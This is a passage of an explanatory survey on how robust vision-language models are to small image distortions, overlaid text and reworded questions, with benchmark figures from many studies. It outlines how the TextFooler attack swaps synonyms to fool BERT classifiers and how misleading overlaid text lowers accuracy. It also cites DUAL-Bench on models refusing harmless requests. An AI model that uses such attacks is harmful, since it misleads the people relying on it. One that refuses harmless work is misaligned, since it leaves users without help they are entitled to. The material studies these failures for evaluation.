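That 78% is less alarming than it sounds, because it is an average over free-form answers, where a different phrasing counts as movement even if the meaning is the same. The average also includes inputs that did not flip. Flips alone can hardly account for it, since the 19% of inputs that flipped would have had to move four times the distance between unrelated images. The figure is also specific to one small model. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the same kind of text produced only 18% of the distance between unrelated images, yet the flip rate was slightly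 higher, at 20.3%. The amount of movement is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a model's answers are.

Some movement in the representation is also necessary. A model whose representation ignored the red text could not answer a question about what the text said. Movement is a fault when it makes the answer easier to overturn. The margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the runner-up, measures this more directly. If a shift halves the margin without changing the answer, the next small change is more likely to flip the answer.

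The direction in which a change moves the model's internal state may matter more than the distance. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that changes that flipped an answer moved the internal state further, on average, than changes that did not. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the two groups moved it almost equally far, 15.2 for flips and 15.6 for non-flips, but in different directions. The results may differ because Rosenfeld and colleagues compared different kinds of change, some much stronger than others, while Jung and colleagues drew their variants from narrow ranges of one kind at a time.

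To test whether the directions matter, Jung and colleagues identified the main directions of movement in examples whose answers flipped, then weakened those directions while the model was writing its answer. In one test on Qwen3-VL-8B, this restored 64.5% of the flipped answers but also changed about 12% of the answers that had been stable. The method restores the original answer whether or not it was correct, so it improves consistency without necessarily improving accuracy.

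### Larger and newer models

The next table shows how accuracy and stability vary with size in three families of open models, using SeedBench results from *Same Answer, Different Representations*.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Flip rate for instructive text | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
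| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

The paper attributes the higher flip rates of larger models to sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. The weakest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, may have a low flip rate for a simpler reason. It scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that often picks the same letter regardless of the picture will seldom flip. The Qwen models show no steady trend with size, since the 8B model is almost as stable as the 2B one. Rosenfeld and colleagues found fewer flips in the larger model, with at least one flip on 52% of images for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 36% for the 7B version. These results rule out a simple rule that larger models are more stable, but they don't show that larger models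 are less stable.

Overlaid text can also mislead far larger models. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) reports that misleading text on video frames lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B by 41.8 points on one benchmark.

Jung and colleagues tested commercial models from 2026 and open models on physics questions that require several steps of reasoning, using images made about half a photographic stop brighter or darker. Each image had 15 variants. At least one variant changed the answer on 9.6% of questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For the open models, this happened on 47.6% of questions for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The more accurate models were also more stable in this comparison.

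These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a small change more chances to affect the answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical images until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it then reached different answers. Such splits usually happen where the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities. The probabilities differed by less than 0.3 in 93% of splits, compared with 12% of other tokens.

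Jung and colleagues switched off random sampling for the open models, and a repeat of one complete setting reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. They report no such control for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and commercial reasoning models can give different answers to the same input. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) sent identical requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro several times and found that 16% to 37% of 43 video clips, depending on the setup, got inconsistent labels. Those were difficult yes-or-no judgements, so the rate on physics questions may be much lower.

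Even a little sampling noise would matter over 15 attempts. If noise alone changed an answer 0.7% of the time, independently on each attempt, about 10% of questions would flip at least once, matching the result for GPT-5.5. A rate of 1.6% would be enough to match the result for Claude Opus 4.8. Of GPT-5.5's 41 unstable questions, 31 were also unstable for Qwen3-VL-8B, but noise could produce this overlap too, since it would probably also affect mostly difficult questions. Noise may also explain GPT-4o's results in the earlier test, where five quite different geometric changes each gave a flip rate of 8%. Sending each unchanged image as many times as there are variants would show how many of these flips the perturbations cause.

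## Turning up the strength of image distortion

The shifts, padding and crops in the last section move an image by a few pixels. Blur, noise, compression and warping range from invisible to destructive. Strengthening one of these distortions usually makes the test harder, with some odd exceptions. But a stronger setting often doesn't mean a harder test when comparing different distortions, because a mild setting of one can reduce a model's accuracy more than the harshest setting of another.

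### Mild and heavy distortions compared

*VLM-RobustBench* applies its 133 distortion settings to two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly tests what a model can see in a picture, while MMMU-Pro has university-level questions that need reasoning. The latest version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier version has the same main results and a full breakdown for nine open models that answer with a single letter. The detailed figures below are for those nine unless stated otherwise.

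The main measure is the drop in accuracy from clean to distorted images, in percentage points. The next table gives the average drop on MMBench for three Qwen3-VL models.

| Distortion | Setting, from low to high | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging) | 1.5 to 6 times | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic warping | deformation of 30 to 180 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | zoom of 2% to 10% | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
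| Solarising (inverting bright pixels) | threshold of 200 to 64 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Pixelation | 90% to 20% of the original scale | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Shot noise (grain) | light level of 25 to 5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Glass blur | blur width of 0.5 to 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Darkening | 70% to 10% of the original brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | quality of 80 to 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

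Glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels to imitate a view through textured glass. Across all nine models, its lowest setting lowers scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, more than most distortions do at their highest setting. The lowest level of upsampling also does more harm than the heaviest JPEG compression. Turning the picture upside down lowers MMBench scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 adjustable distortions do at full strength, and mirroring it lowers them by 6.9.

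Glass blur also does less harm to the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families as its setting rises, which widens the blur. If the pixel scrambling stays the same, a wider blur may smooth over the jagged edges that the scrambling leaves and make the "high" version easier to read.

The researchers suggest that scrambling and warping disturb the patches that image encoders work with, while darkening and compression leave the local layout intact. Consistent with this, geometric and resampling distortions account for 65.5% of the cases on MMBench where a model lost more than 10 points. Solarising doesn't fit this explanation well, since it moves no pixels, yet the Qwen models lose 5.5 points at its lowest setting.

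### How well severity predicts the drop

On average, stronger distortion still causes more errors. The share of MMBench answers that go from right to wrong rises from 1.8% at low settings to 3.4% at middle settings and 6.3% at high settings.

The researchers tested the link separately for each model and distortion by checking whether a lower setting ever did more harm than the next one up. It did in 30% of the three-step series on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no bearing on the drop, this would happen in 83% of series, because only one of the six possible orders of three different drops rises at every step. The rank correlation between severity and drop, which is 1 when every step up does more harm, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. Within one distortion, severity therefore predicts the drop fairly well on MMBench but poorly on MMMU-Pro.

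Chance may explain part of the MMMU-Pro result. The researchers argue that the reversals reflect real model behaviour, because the models' answers and the distortions are repeatable. But they tested a sample of 532 MMMU-Pro questions, and most drops there are small. A difference of one question counts as a reversal, so another sample could order the three settings differently.

Comparing across distortions has another weakness, which is that "low" and "high" are filter settings, so low glass blur and low compression may not look equally bad to a person. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) addressed this in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* by adjusting 18 distortions to the same four levels of LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two pictures look. Their pilot study tested six models on 100 questions about images containing text.

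Distortions of equal visual strength had very different effects on accuracy. Averaged over models and levels, pixelation removed 46% of the models' clean accuracy and glass blur 45%, while fog removed 4% and frost 2%. LPIPS only approximates human vision, but a gap of more than twentyfold is hard to attribute to measurement error. Accuracy also rose in about 30% of the steps to a higher distortion level, although with 100 questions many of those rises could be chance.

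### Accuracy that never depended on the image

A distortion can only remove accuracy that the image supplied. *VLM-RobustBench* measures this contribution, called visual gain, by subtracting accuracy with no image from accuracy with the clean image. Visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the visual gain gives the share of the image's contribution that the distortion destroys.

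Scores drop less on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but at the highest settings models lose an average of 13.0% of the image's contribution on MMMU-Pro, compared with 9.7% on MMBench. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the strongest upsampling and warping raise this loss above 100%, so the model did worse with the distorted image than with none. But averaged over all 133 settings, the same model scored slightly higher on distorted images than on clean ones. It seems to have used the images so little that we can infer almost nothing about its robustness from its small drop.

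A model that makes better use of the picture can lose more accuracy when the picture is distorted. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro questions when it answered directly, and it lost 8.9 points under its worst distortion. The version trained to write out its reasoning scored 50.0% and lost 23.1 points under its worst distortion. That version samples its answers at random, so a little of the difference may be noise.

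Another common score is the mean corruption error, which divides a model's error rate on distorted images by that of a reference model and averages the result over all distortions. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score on MMBench, 62.9% with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. But on clean images its error rate is already 63% of Gemma-3-12B's (9.3% against 14.7%). The score therefore ranks these two models by ordinary accuracy and measures very little of how well they withstand distortion.

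### Distortions that may remove the answer

Some of the largest drops come from changes that can alter the correct answer. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right and reverses any writing, and inverting the colours turns a red car cyan. Those two changes and the upside-down flip are therefore partly invalid tests for questions about position, text or colour. The MMBench category with the largest average drop, 5.3 points, covers image style, which a filter can change directly.

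Upsampling by a factor of six lowers the scores of all nine models by 26 to 34 points, the worst result in the benchmark. The researchers attribute the drop to artefacts from the pixels that software adds to enlarge an image. The strongest downsampling, which shrinks the image to 15% of its scale, lowers scores by only 5 to 10 points even though, unlike upsampling, it discards detail.

The meaning of this result depends on whether software crops the enlarged picture back to its original dimensions. If it does, less than 3% of the scene remains and many questions have no answer. Otherwise, the picture still contains every object and the models have failed badly. Cropping seems more likely, because Gemma-3-12B lost 32.1 points even though it normally resizes pictures to a fixed size before encoding them, which would undo most of a plain enlargement.

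The similar losses also fit this explanation, since missing evidence should hurt all models about equally. The researchers instead attribute the pattern to a real weakness, which models with similar encoders could share. Having a few people answer the same questions from the same distorted images would show which explanation is right.

### The smallest distortion a model reports noticing

Instead of measuring lost accuracy, an evaluator can look for the point at which a distortion first registers with the model at all. Vision scientists call the smallest change that a person can perceive the just noticeable difference. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, apply the idea to VLMs as follows:

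1. Show the model the original picture together with a slightly distorted copy, and ask whether there is a noticeable difference in, for example, contrast. The model answers yes or no and explains its answer.
2. Raise the distortion one level at a time until the model says yes. A second language model checks that the explanation doesn't contradict the answer.
3. Accept that level as the threshold only if the model also says yes at the next two levels, which guards against a stray answer.
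4. Use the accepted picture as the new reference and repeat, to find the next noticeable step.

Their dataset has 21,598 original images and 489,065 altered ones. Most of the distortions have 50 or 100 levels. They include blur, noise, compression, colour changes, masks, text and QR-code watermarks of varying transparency, and small camera movements in a simulated room. The researchers tested 20 models and 12 people, and the models, including GPT-4o, did far worse than the people.

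A pilot study with 50 photographs and 50 levels of contrast change shows the size of the gap. People first noticed a difference from the original at about level 5.8. The next table covers three parts of the scale. The first row gives how many more levels people needed to notice a change, and the other rows give the share of comparisons in which a model correctly reported one.

| | Levels 5 to 10 | Levels 20 to 30 | Levels 40 to 50 |
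|---|---|---|---|
| People: further levels needed | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 14% | 25% | 37% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 1% | 7% | 1% |

Most of these models usually miss the change between levels 40 and 50, a range where people need little more than one level to see a difference. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported the change more often than models many times its size, but it may simply tend to say yes, because it also reported a difference in 75% of comparisons between levels 0 and 5, where people notice nothing. Testing with pairs of identical pictures would show how often a model reports a difference that isn't there.

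The contrast scale has a quirk of its own. Chen and colleagues found that several image encoders represented a picture at level 10 as slightly more similar to the original than the same picture at level 5, and took this as a sign of a blind spot. The filter replaces each pixel's brightness *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − 0.5))),

and *k* falls from 5 to 0.5 as the level rises. At mid-grey the slope of this curve is *k*/4. A slope of 1 leaves contrast in the mid-tones unchanged, and the curve reaches it at *k* = 4, around level 12. Below that level the filter raises mid-tone contrast, and above it the filter lowers it. For a picture made mostly of mid-tones, level 10 really is closer to the original than level 5, so at least part of the apparent blind spot may come from the scale.

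Noticing a distortion is also different from changing an answer because of it. In the procedure, the model sees both pictures and answers a question about the distortion itself, while in a robustness test it answers a question about the content of one picture. A model could report that a photograph of a bus has become blurred and still correctly call the bus red. It could also miss a faint scramble of pixels in a side-by-side comparison but miscount the passengers because of it. Chen and colleagues write that changes below the threshold "will not affect the response of the LMM" (their term for a VLM), but the procedure shows this only for the comparison question. They also point out that a low threshold can be a disadvantage as well as an advantage, because a model that registers finer changes may be easier to disturb.

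The just noticeable difference therefore can't substitute for *m*, the smallest strength at which a model's answer changes. To find *m*, an evaluator has to ask the content question at each level.

### Distorted text, charts and tables

Distortion is especially risky when the answer depends on text. If blur turns an 8 into a 3 on a receipt, the image no longer gives the correct total, even if the rest of the picture looks fine. The benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions that depend on text. Of these, 482 cover documents, signs, receipts, handwriting and written mathematics, and 330 cover charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The questions require some reasoning as well as reading, so one misread digit can make a whole calculation wrong.

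The benchmark uses glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, artificial snow and a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue layers apart by 3 to 5 pixels. Each distortion is applied at three strengths, giving 15 conditions. The next table shows results for five of the 18 models tested. "Worst case" is a model's accuracy in its worst condition as a share of its accuracy on undistorted images.

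| Model | Documents: clean accuracy | Documents: worst case | Charts and tables: clean accuracy | Charts and tables: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7% | 92% | 71.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 80% | 71.8% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 88% | 78.2% | 62% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 84% | 55.5% | 74% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9% | 79% | 61.5% | 65% |

Every system but one, a pipeline that passes extracted text to GPT-5.1, lost more accuracy on charts and tables than on documents. On average, systems kept 83% of their clean accuracy in the worst condition on documents and 68% on charts, tables and diagrams. The colour shift caused much of the loss on charts, tables and diagrams, and at full strength it reduced several models' accuracy by more than 40% from the clean level. Taking the worst of 15 conditions slightly exaggerates the loss, because the lowest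 score partly reflects chance.

It is unclear whether the questions stayed answerable. Two graduate students reviewed the questions and answers, but Cheng and colleagues report no similar check of the distorted images. They say that the settings keep text legible "at lower severity levels", which does not cover the higher ones. They did drop pixelation from the main test because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate strength.

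The settings are also in pixels and don't scale with the size of the text. A colour shift of 5 pixels hardly matters for a headline 80 pixels tall, but it can make 10-pixel axis labels unreadable. The same "high" setting can therefore be a fair test for questions about the headline but not for questions about the labels.

Comparing two models gives a partial check on whether the distortions erased the evidence needed to answer. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, correctly answered at least 61% of the questions about charts, tables and diagrams in every condition. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was more accurate on the clean images but fell 29 points, to about 49%, in its worst condition. So in that condition, Gemini answered correctly and Qwen did not on at least 12% of the questions, though both saw the same distorted images. Except where Gemini guessed correctly, those images must still have contained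 the evidence. Erased evidence could account for some of the rest of Qwen's drop.

GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without the image, in many cases because the wording already contained the necessary numbers. Questions that don't need the image raise every model's worst-case figure.

Combining distortions is another way to make a test stronger. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered the score on the document questions by 12.7 points, almost twice the 6.6-point sum of their separate effects. Pixelation and warping together lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Most of the other differences in this trial are too small to interpret, because GPT-5.1's clean score on the same questions differed by a point between the trial and the main experiment.

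### Choosing distortions by their effect

Test designers have to choose which distortions to include before they run the final test on any model. Cheng and colleagues chose theirs partly because they lowered models' performance a lot and separated strong models from weak ones. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) instead wanted changes that would not affect a model's ability to read the text in an image.

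*DUAL-Bench* tests whether safety training makes VLMs refuse harmless requests. Each image shows a written instruction, either harmful or harmless, and the user only asks the model to describe the image. The five changes made to the images are a photographic background, a noisy background, rotation, smaller type and a translation of the written instruction. Ren and colleagues reason that if the text stays fully readable, any new refusal comes from the model's safety behaviour rather than a failure to read it.

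One way to find such changes would be to keep only those that barely lower the models' accuracy. This would help validity, because changes that make the text unreadable normally lower accuracy and would be rejected. But it would also remove valid tests that models fail. Suppose one distortion erases the text in 10% of images and leaves the rest easy to read, while another leaves all the text clear to people but makes the model misread 10% of it. Both lower accuracy by 10 points, so both would be rejected, even though the second is the one most needed in a robustness test.

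If designers select changes for their small effect on reading and then report that models read robustly, they have largely built the result into the test. A benchmark that measures refusals is less exposed to this problem, because a change that leaves reading intact can still affect whether a model refuses. In *DUAL-Bench*, some models changed their behaviour considerably. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on harmful images rose from 70% to 82% with a noisy background, whereas the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 points on average across the changes.

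The pilot study of 18 distortions shows how much the choice of distortions alone can change a result. The five that Cheng and colleagues kept removed 30% of the models' clean accuracy on average, compared with 18% for all 18. The five with the least effect (frost, fog, lower contrast, moiré patterns and darkening) removed only 4%. The models, questions and visual strength were the same in each case, so a designer could have reported either severe fragility or near-perfect robustness by choosing a different five.

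A safer rule is to keep a distortion in the test if people can still answer the question from the distorted image, whether or not the tested models can. For written material, text-extraction software can do some of this checking, and Ren and colleagues used it to check readability. But the software can make mistakes, and it may fail on distorted text that a person can easily read.

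## Rewording the question without changing it

An evaluator can also perturb the question and leave the image unchanged. Text can't be altered in small, measured steps the way an image can be blurred by gradually increasing the radius. A single new word may or may not change the correct answer, so most of the work in a rewording test is checking that the correct answer is still the same.

### From single letters to other languages

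Text changes can alter characters, words, whole sentences or the language used. The next table shows each kind of change applied to the question "How many buses are on the street?", asked about the earlier photograph of one near bus and one distant bus. Both are city buses, so the correct answer is two.

| Level | The answer stays two | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "How many bsues are on the street?" | "How many busts are on the street?" |
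| Words | "How many buses are on the road?" | "How many coaches are on the street?" |
| Whole sentence | "Count the buses you can see on the street." | "How many buses can you see clearly on the street?" |
| Translation | "Combien de bus y a-t-il dans la rue ?" | "Combien d'autocars y a-t-il dans la rue ?" |

Swapped letters rarely trouble a reader, but they change the tokens the model receives. Some character edits are invisible, such as one listed by Tran (2026) in *perturber* that replaces a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. But a typo can also produce another real word and change the question. If "Are there buses on the street?" becomes "Are there busts on the street?", the correct answer for a street with buses but no statues changes from yes to no.

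Substituting "road" keeps the answer the same, but the near-synonym "coaches" can change it. To a British reader a coach is a long-distance vehicle, so the answer becomes zero, though an American reader might still count two. Rewording the whole sentence gives the most freedom, which makes it easy to add a small word that changes the question. Adding "clearly", for example, excludes the distant bus and lowers the answer to one. Translation can also change the question, because languages categorize things differently. French "autocars" are long-distance coaches, so the answer is again zero.

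### Two surveys of one attack

Researchers who attacked text-only models in the late 2010s already had to show that their edits kept the meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler, a program that fools classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. It deletes each word in turn to see which matter most to the classifier. Starting with the most important, it tries up to 50 replacements with similar word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning). It discards any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and continues until the classifier's label changes. On film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words.

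That result shows fragility only if the edited reviews still mean the same thing as the originals. Jin and colleagues asked two people to rate each edited text as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and scored these ratings 1, 0.5 and 0. The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs drawn from image captions.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked a clearer question about TextFooler's output. They showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An attack needed an average of 4 to pass. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly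 romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Both surveys included film reviews from the same collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averaged 0.91 in the earlier survey and 0.59 (originally 3.37) in the later one. Morris and colleagues blame the word "similar", because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. But the attacked classifiers also differed, and so did the raters and answer options. Jin and colleagues used two educated volunteers and offered three answers, while Morris and colleagues used ten paid crowd workers per text and offered five. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap, but nobody varied the wording while keeping everything else the same.

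Morris and colleagues added a grammar checker to TextFooler and tightened its similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the edits kept the meaning. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Stricter limits also reject some good rewordings, so some of the lost successes were valid.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 378 people and nine attacks that swap words in film and service reviews. People's judgement of whether a review was positive or negative matched the dataset's label for 88.8% of unedited texts but only 71.9% of edited ones. The rate for individual attacks ranged from 55.4%, hardly better than guessing, to 87.5%.

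TextFooler reached 85.9%, not significantly below the unedited texts. Yet people rated it only 2.47 for preserving meaning on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and the nine attacks averaged 2.11. A review can therefore lose much of its meaning and still be a valid test of sentiment.

Replacing a word is more likely to change the answer when the text is a question about an image, since the answer often depends on one noun. Jin and colleagues found a similar case among their own errors. Replacing "kid" with "girl" seldom affects whether a review is positive, but "a girl is running" no longer follows from a sentence about a running kid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the size of an edit and its validity, so the number of changed words doesn't help identify valid edits either.

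### Reworded and translated visual questions

Rosenfeld and colleagues gave VLMs ten rewordings of each question, written by the language model Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B also translated each question into 11 languages and added a request to answer in English. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which changed its answer about the monarch butterflies after a two-pixel shift, also switched from "yes" to "no" when the question was reworded as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

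The next table compares this model's results on NaturalBench with the earlier results for image changes. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the model's overall accuracy of 78.7%.

| Changes | Questions with a stable answer | Accuracy on stable questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rewordings | 67% | 85% | about 66% |
| 11 translations | 61% | 87% | about 66% |
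| 27 image changes | 71% | 88% | about 56% |
| All of these | 43% | 91% | about 69% |

Rewording and translation changed the answers to more questions than the image changes did, even though there were fewer than half as many variants. But an answer that changes under rewording is a weaker sign of an error than one that changes with the image. Stability under rewording also correlates less with the model's confidence (0.28, compared with 0.76 for image changes).

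Invalid rewordings could contribute to both results. The prompt asked Qwen3-8B for equivalent questions, but Rosenfeld and colleagues report no check that it wrote them. A few bad rewordings can do a lot of damage to a per-question figure. If 4% of them had a different correct answer, spread at random, the share of questions with at least one would be

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%.

A model that answered all of these correctly would look unstable on a third of the questions, which is what Rosenfeld and colleagues measured. Bad rewordings probably cluster on a few awkward questions, though, which would make the effect smaller.

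When the question is translated, some of the instability may arise because the model is weaker in Vietnamese or Arabic, which is a real fault but a different one from sensitivity to wording. A program that compares answers by matching text would also count "oui" as a change from "yes".

The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 VLMs and found that simple changes, such as turning a question into an instruction, did less harm than changes to the expected answer. Long-winded rewordings were among the most disruptive.

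In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested nine VLMs on 92,856 rewordings of questions about chest X-rays. On images from a Boston hospital, flip rates ranged from 3.3% to 36.8%. Synonyms changed 6% to 8% of answers, and new sentence structures changed 10% to 15%. Reframing the question, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%. Answering yes to "any sign" arguably requires weaker evidence, so some of those changed answers may be defensible.

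A model can also keep its answer because it ignores the picture. On one set of these questions, MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had a flip rate of 9.4%, about half the 18.2% of the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time and the smaller one 66.4%. The larger model's lower flip rate may therefore come partly from relying on the text. Repeating the test with a blank image or another patient's X-ray would reveal this reliance.

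### Sampling the neighbourhood of a question

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, use rewordings to estimate uncertainty. Inside a model, each input becomes a point in a space of numbers, and a reliable answer should stay the same at nearby points. Users of a commercial model have no access to that space. But a well-trained model should place two wordings of the same question close together, so asking a reworded question is a way to sample a nearby point from outside. The method has four steps:

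1. Ask the model the original question and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer, but not the question, to a small model trained to write questions. Sample up to five questions that should have this answer.
3. Ask the original model the new questions.
4. Compute its consistency, the share of new questions that get the original answer.

The model that writes the questions can be much smaller than the model it checks. One with about 200 million parameters could flag unreliable answers from BLIP-2, which has 11 billion.

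Khan and Fu tested selective prediction, in which a model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. They used OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. BLIP, an older and smaller VLM, could answer 25% of the questions at an error rate of 20%. Among questions where it gave the same answer to the original and all five rewordings, it could answer 44% at the same error rate.

The gain is smaller than it looks, because only about 40% of the questions are in the consistent group. Answering 44% of them means answering about 18% of all questions, fewer than confidence alone allows. Consistency is more useful when the model gives no confidence score. If BLIP answers every question in the consistent group and no others, its error rate is between 40% and 45%, compared with about 52% on the full set.

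Consistency helped less on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool such models. If 40% of its answers were allowed to be wrong, BLIP could answer 51% of all questions and 53% of those in the most consistent group.

Khan and Fu acknowledge that many of the generated questions are not rewordings. For example, "why are the people hungry?" was generated from "What type of food are the people eating?" They argue that a new question only needs to have the same answer as the original, but the original answer here, "big sandwich", does not answer the new question.

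The method may work partly because the question writer builds on the model's mistakes. Given a photograph of surfers and the answer "unicorns", it wrote "what animals are in the water?" A model that uses the photograph is unlikely to say "unicorns" again, so its consistency falls, as it should for a wrong answer. Such a question helps detect errors, but it would be invalid in a robustness test. VL-Uncertainty instead has a language model reword the original question, so the choice of that model matters.

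### Checking that the meaning survived

Language models often fail to reword a text faithfully when instructed to. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 rewordings that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made of short texts. To pass, a rewording had to keep the meaning, sound natural and make only the requested kind of change. When the task was to switch between active and passive voice, only 33% of GPT-4o's rewordings and 39% of DeepSeek's passed. For synonym swaps, 62% of DeepSeek's passed. Many rewordings failed on the last two points, so the share that changed the meaning is smaller than the share that failed.

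In *PSF-Med*, GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each visual question, and a second language model kept an average of 3.5, which implies that it rejected roughly 31% to 42%.

The easiest filter to run is a similarity threshold. An encoder turns both texts into vectors, and a program keeps the rewording if the vectors point in nearly the same direction. TextFooler used such a filter and still produced the "sappy motorbike".

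Chataigner and colleagues filtered rewordings using a similarity threshold of 0.75 and automatic checks on naturalness and the kind of change. People had rejected a third of the synonym swaps that the filter accepted, and 57% of the switches between active and passive voice. The filter may do even worse on new texts, because the researchers had tuned its thresholds to match those same human judgements. Morris and colleagues used a different encoder and needed a threshold of 0.98 before people agreed that the meaning was preserved, so researchers can't simply reuse one study's threshold in another.

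Mutual entailment is a stricter standard, under which each text must follow from the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan apply it to questions by keeping a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. GPT-5-mini, which they used as the filter, rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation, and the researchers moved these to a separate set of reversed questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs. The two models disagreed on the other 8.4%, which is larger than the flip rates of the steadiest models, so the filter's mistakes could have a large effect on those rates.

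Two judges can also make the same mistake. The paper's examples treat "pneumothorax" as equivalent to "collapsed lung" and "atelectasis" as equivalent to "lung collapse". A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, while atelectasis is a loss of air inside it, but people use "collapsed lung" for both. If an X-ray shows only atelectasis, the correct answer could therefore be "no" to the original question about pneumothorax and "yes" to the reworded one.

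A language-model judge also needs a definition of "the same meaning". *SPARTA* (2025), which rewords prompts for models that mark objects in images, found the usual definitions too broad, because its judge accepted rewordings so long or abstract that they read like riddles. It then used more detailed instructions, required rewordings to get the top score, and filtered out those whose meaning was too far from the original.

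*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether two questions "could be used interchangeably in the same context" and carry the same assumptions. But even a large judge can miss an obvious difference. In Tran's test, Llama-3.3-70B judged "What is the capital of France" and a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" to be the "same".

Human review is slow, and people can miss a problem if they don't compare the rewording with the rest of the item. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which rewords the options in multiple-choice tests, fluent speakers checked 20 rewordings in each language. One question asked for two terms that describe weather. The option "wind direction and amount of erosion" had become "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", which has the same content but is no longer a pair of terms. Reviewers noticed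 this only because they also considered the question.

For a VLM, the reviewer also needs the image. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, one model succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". The paper presents 15 sets of instructions for which this model's success rates differed significantly between wordings, after removing eight more sets because the scene made their wording ambiguous. Similarly, "road" can replace "street" in the question about buses, but not if the photograph also shows a motorway with buses on it.

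### Different edits under the same name

Even when rewordings are valid, results from different studies can be hard to compare. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits on meaning, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, with success rates of 12.0% against 10.6% under strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under loose ones.

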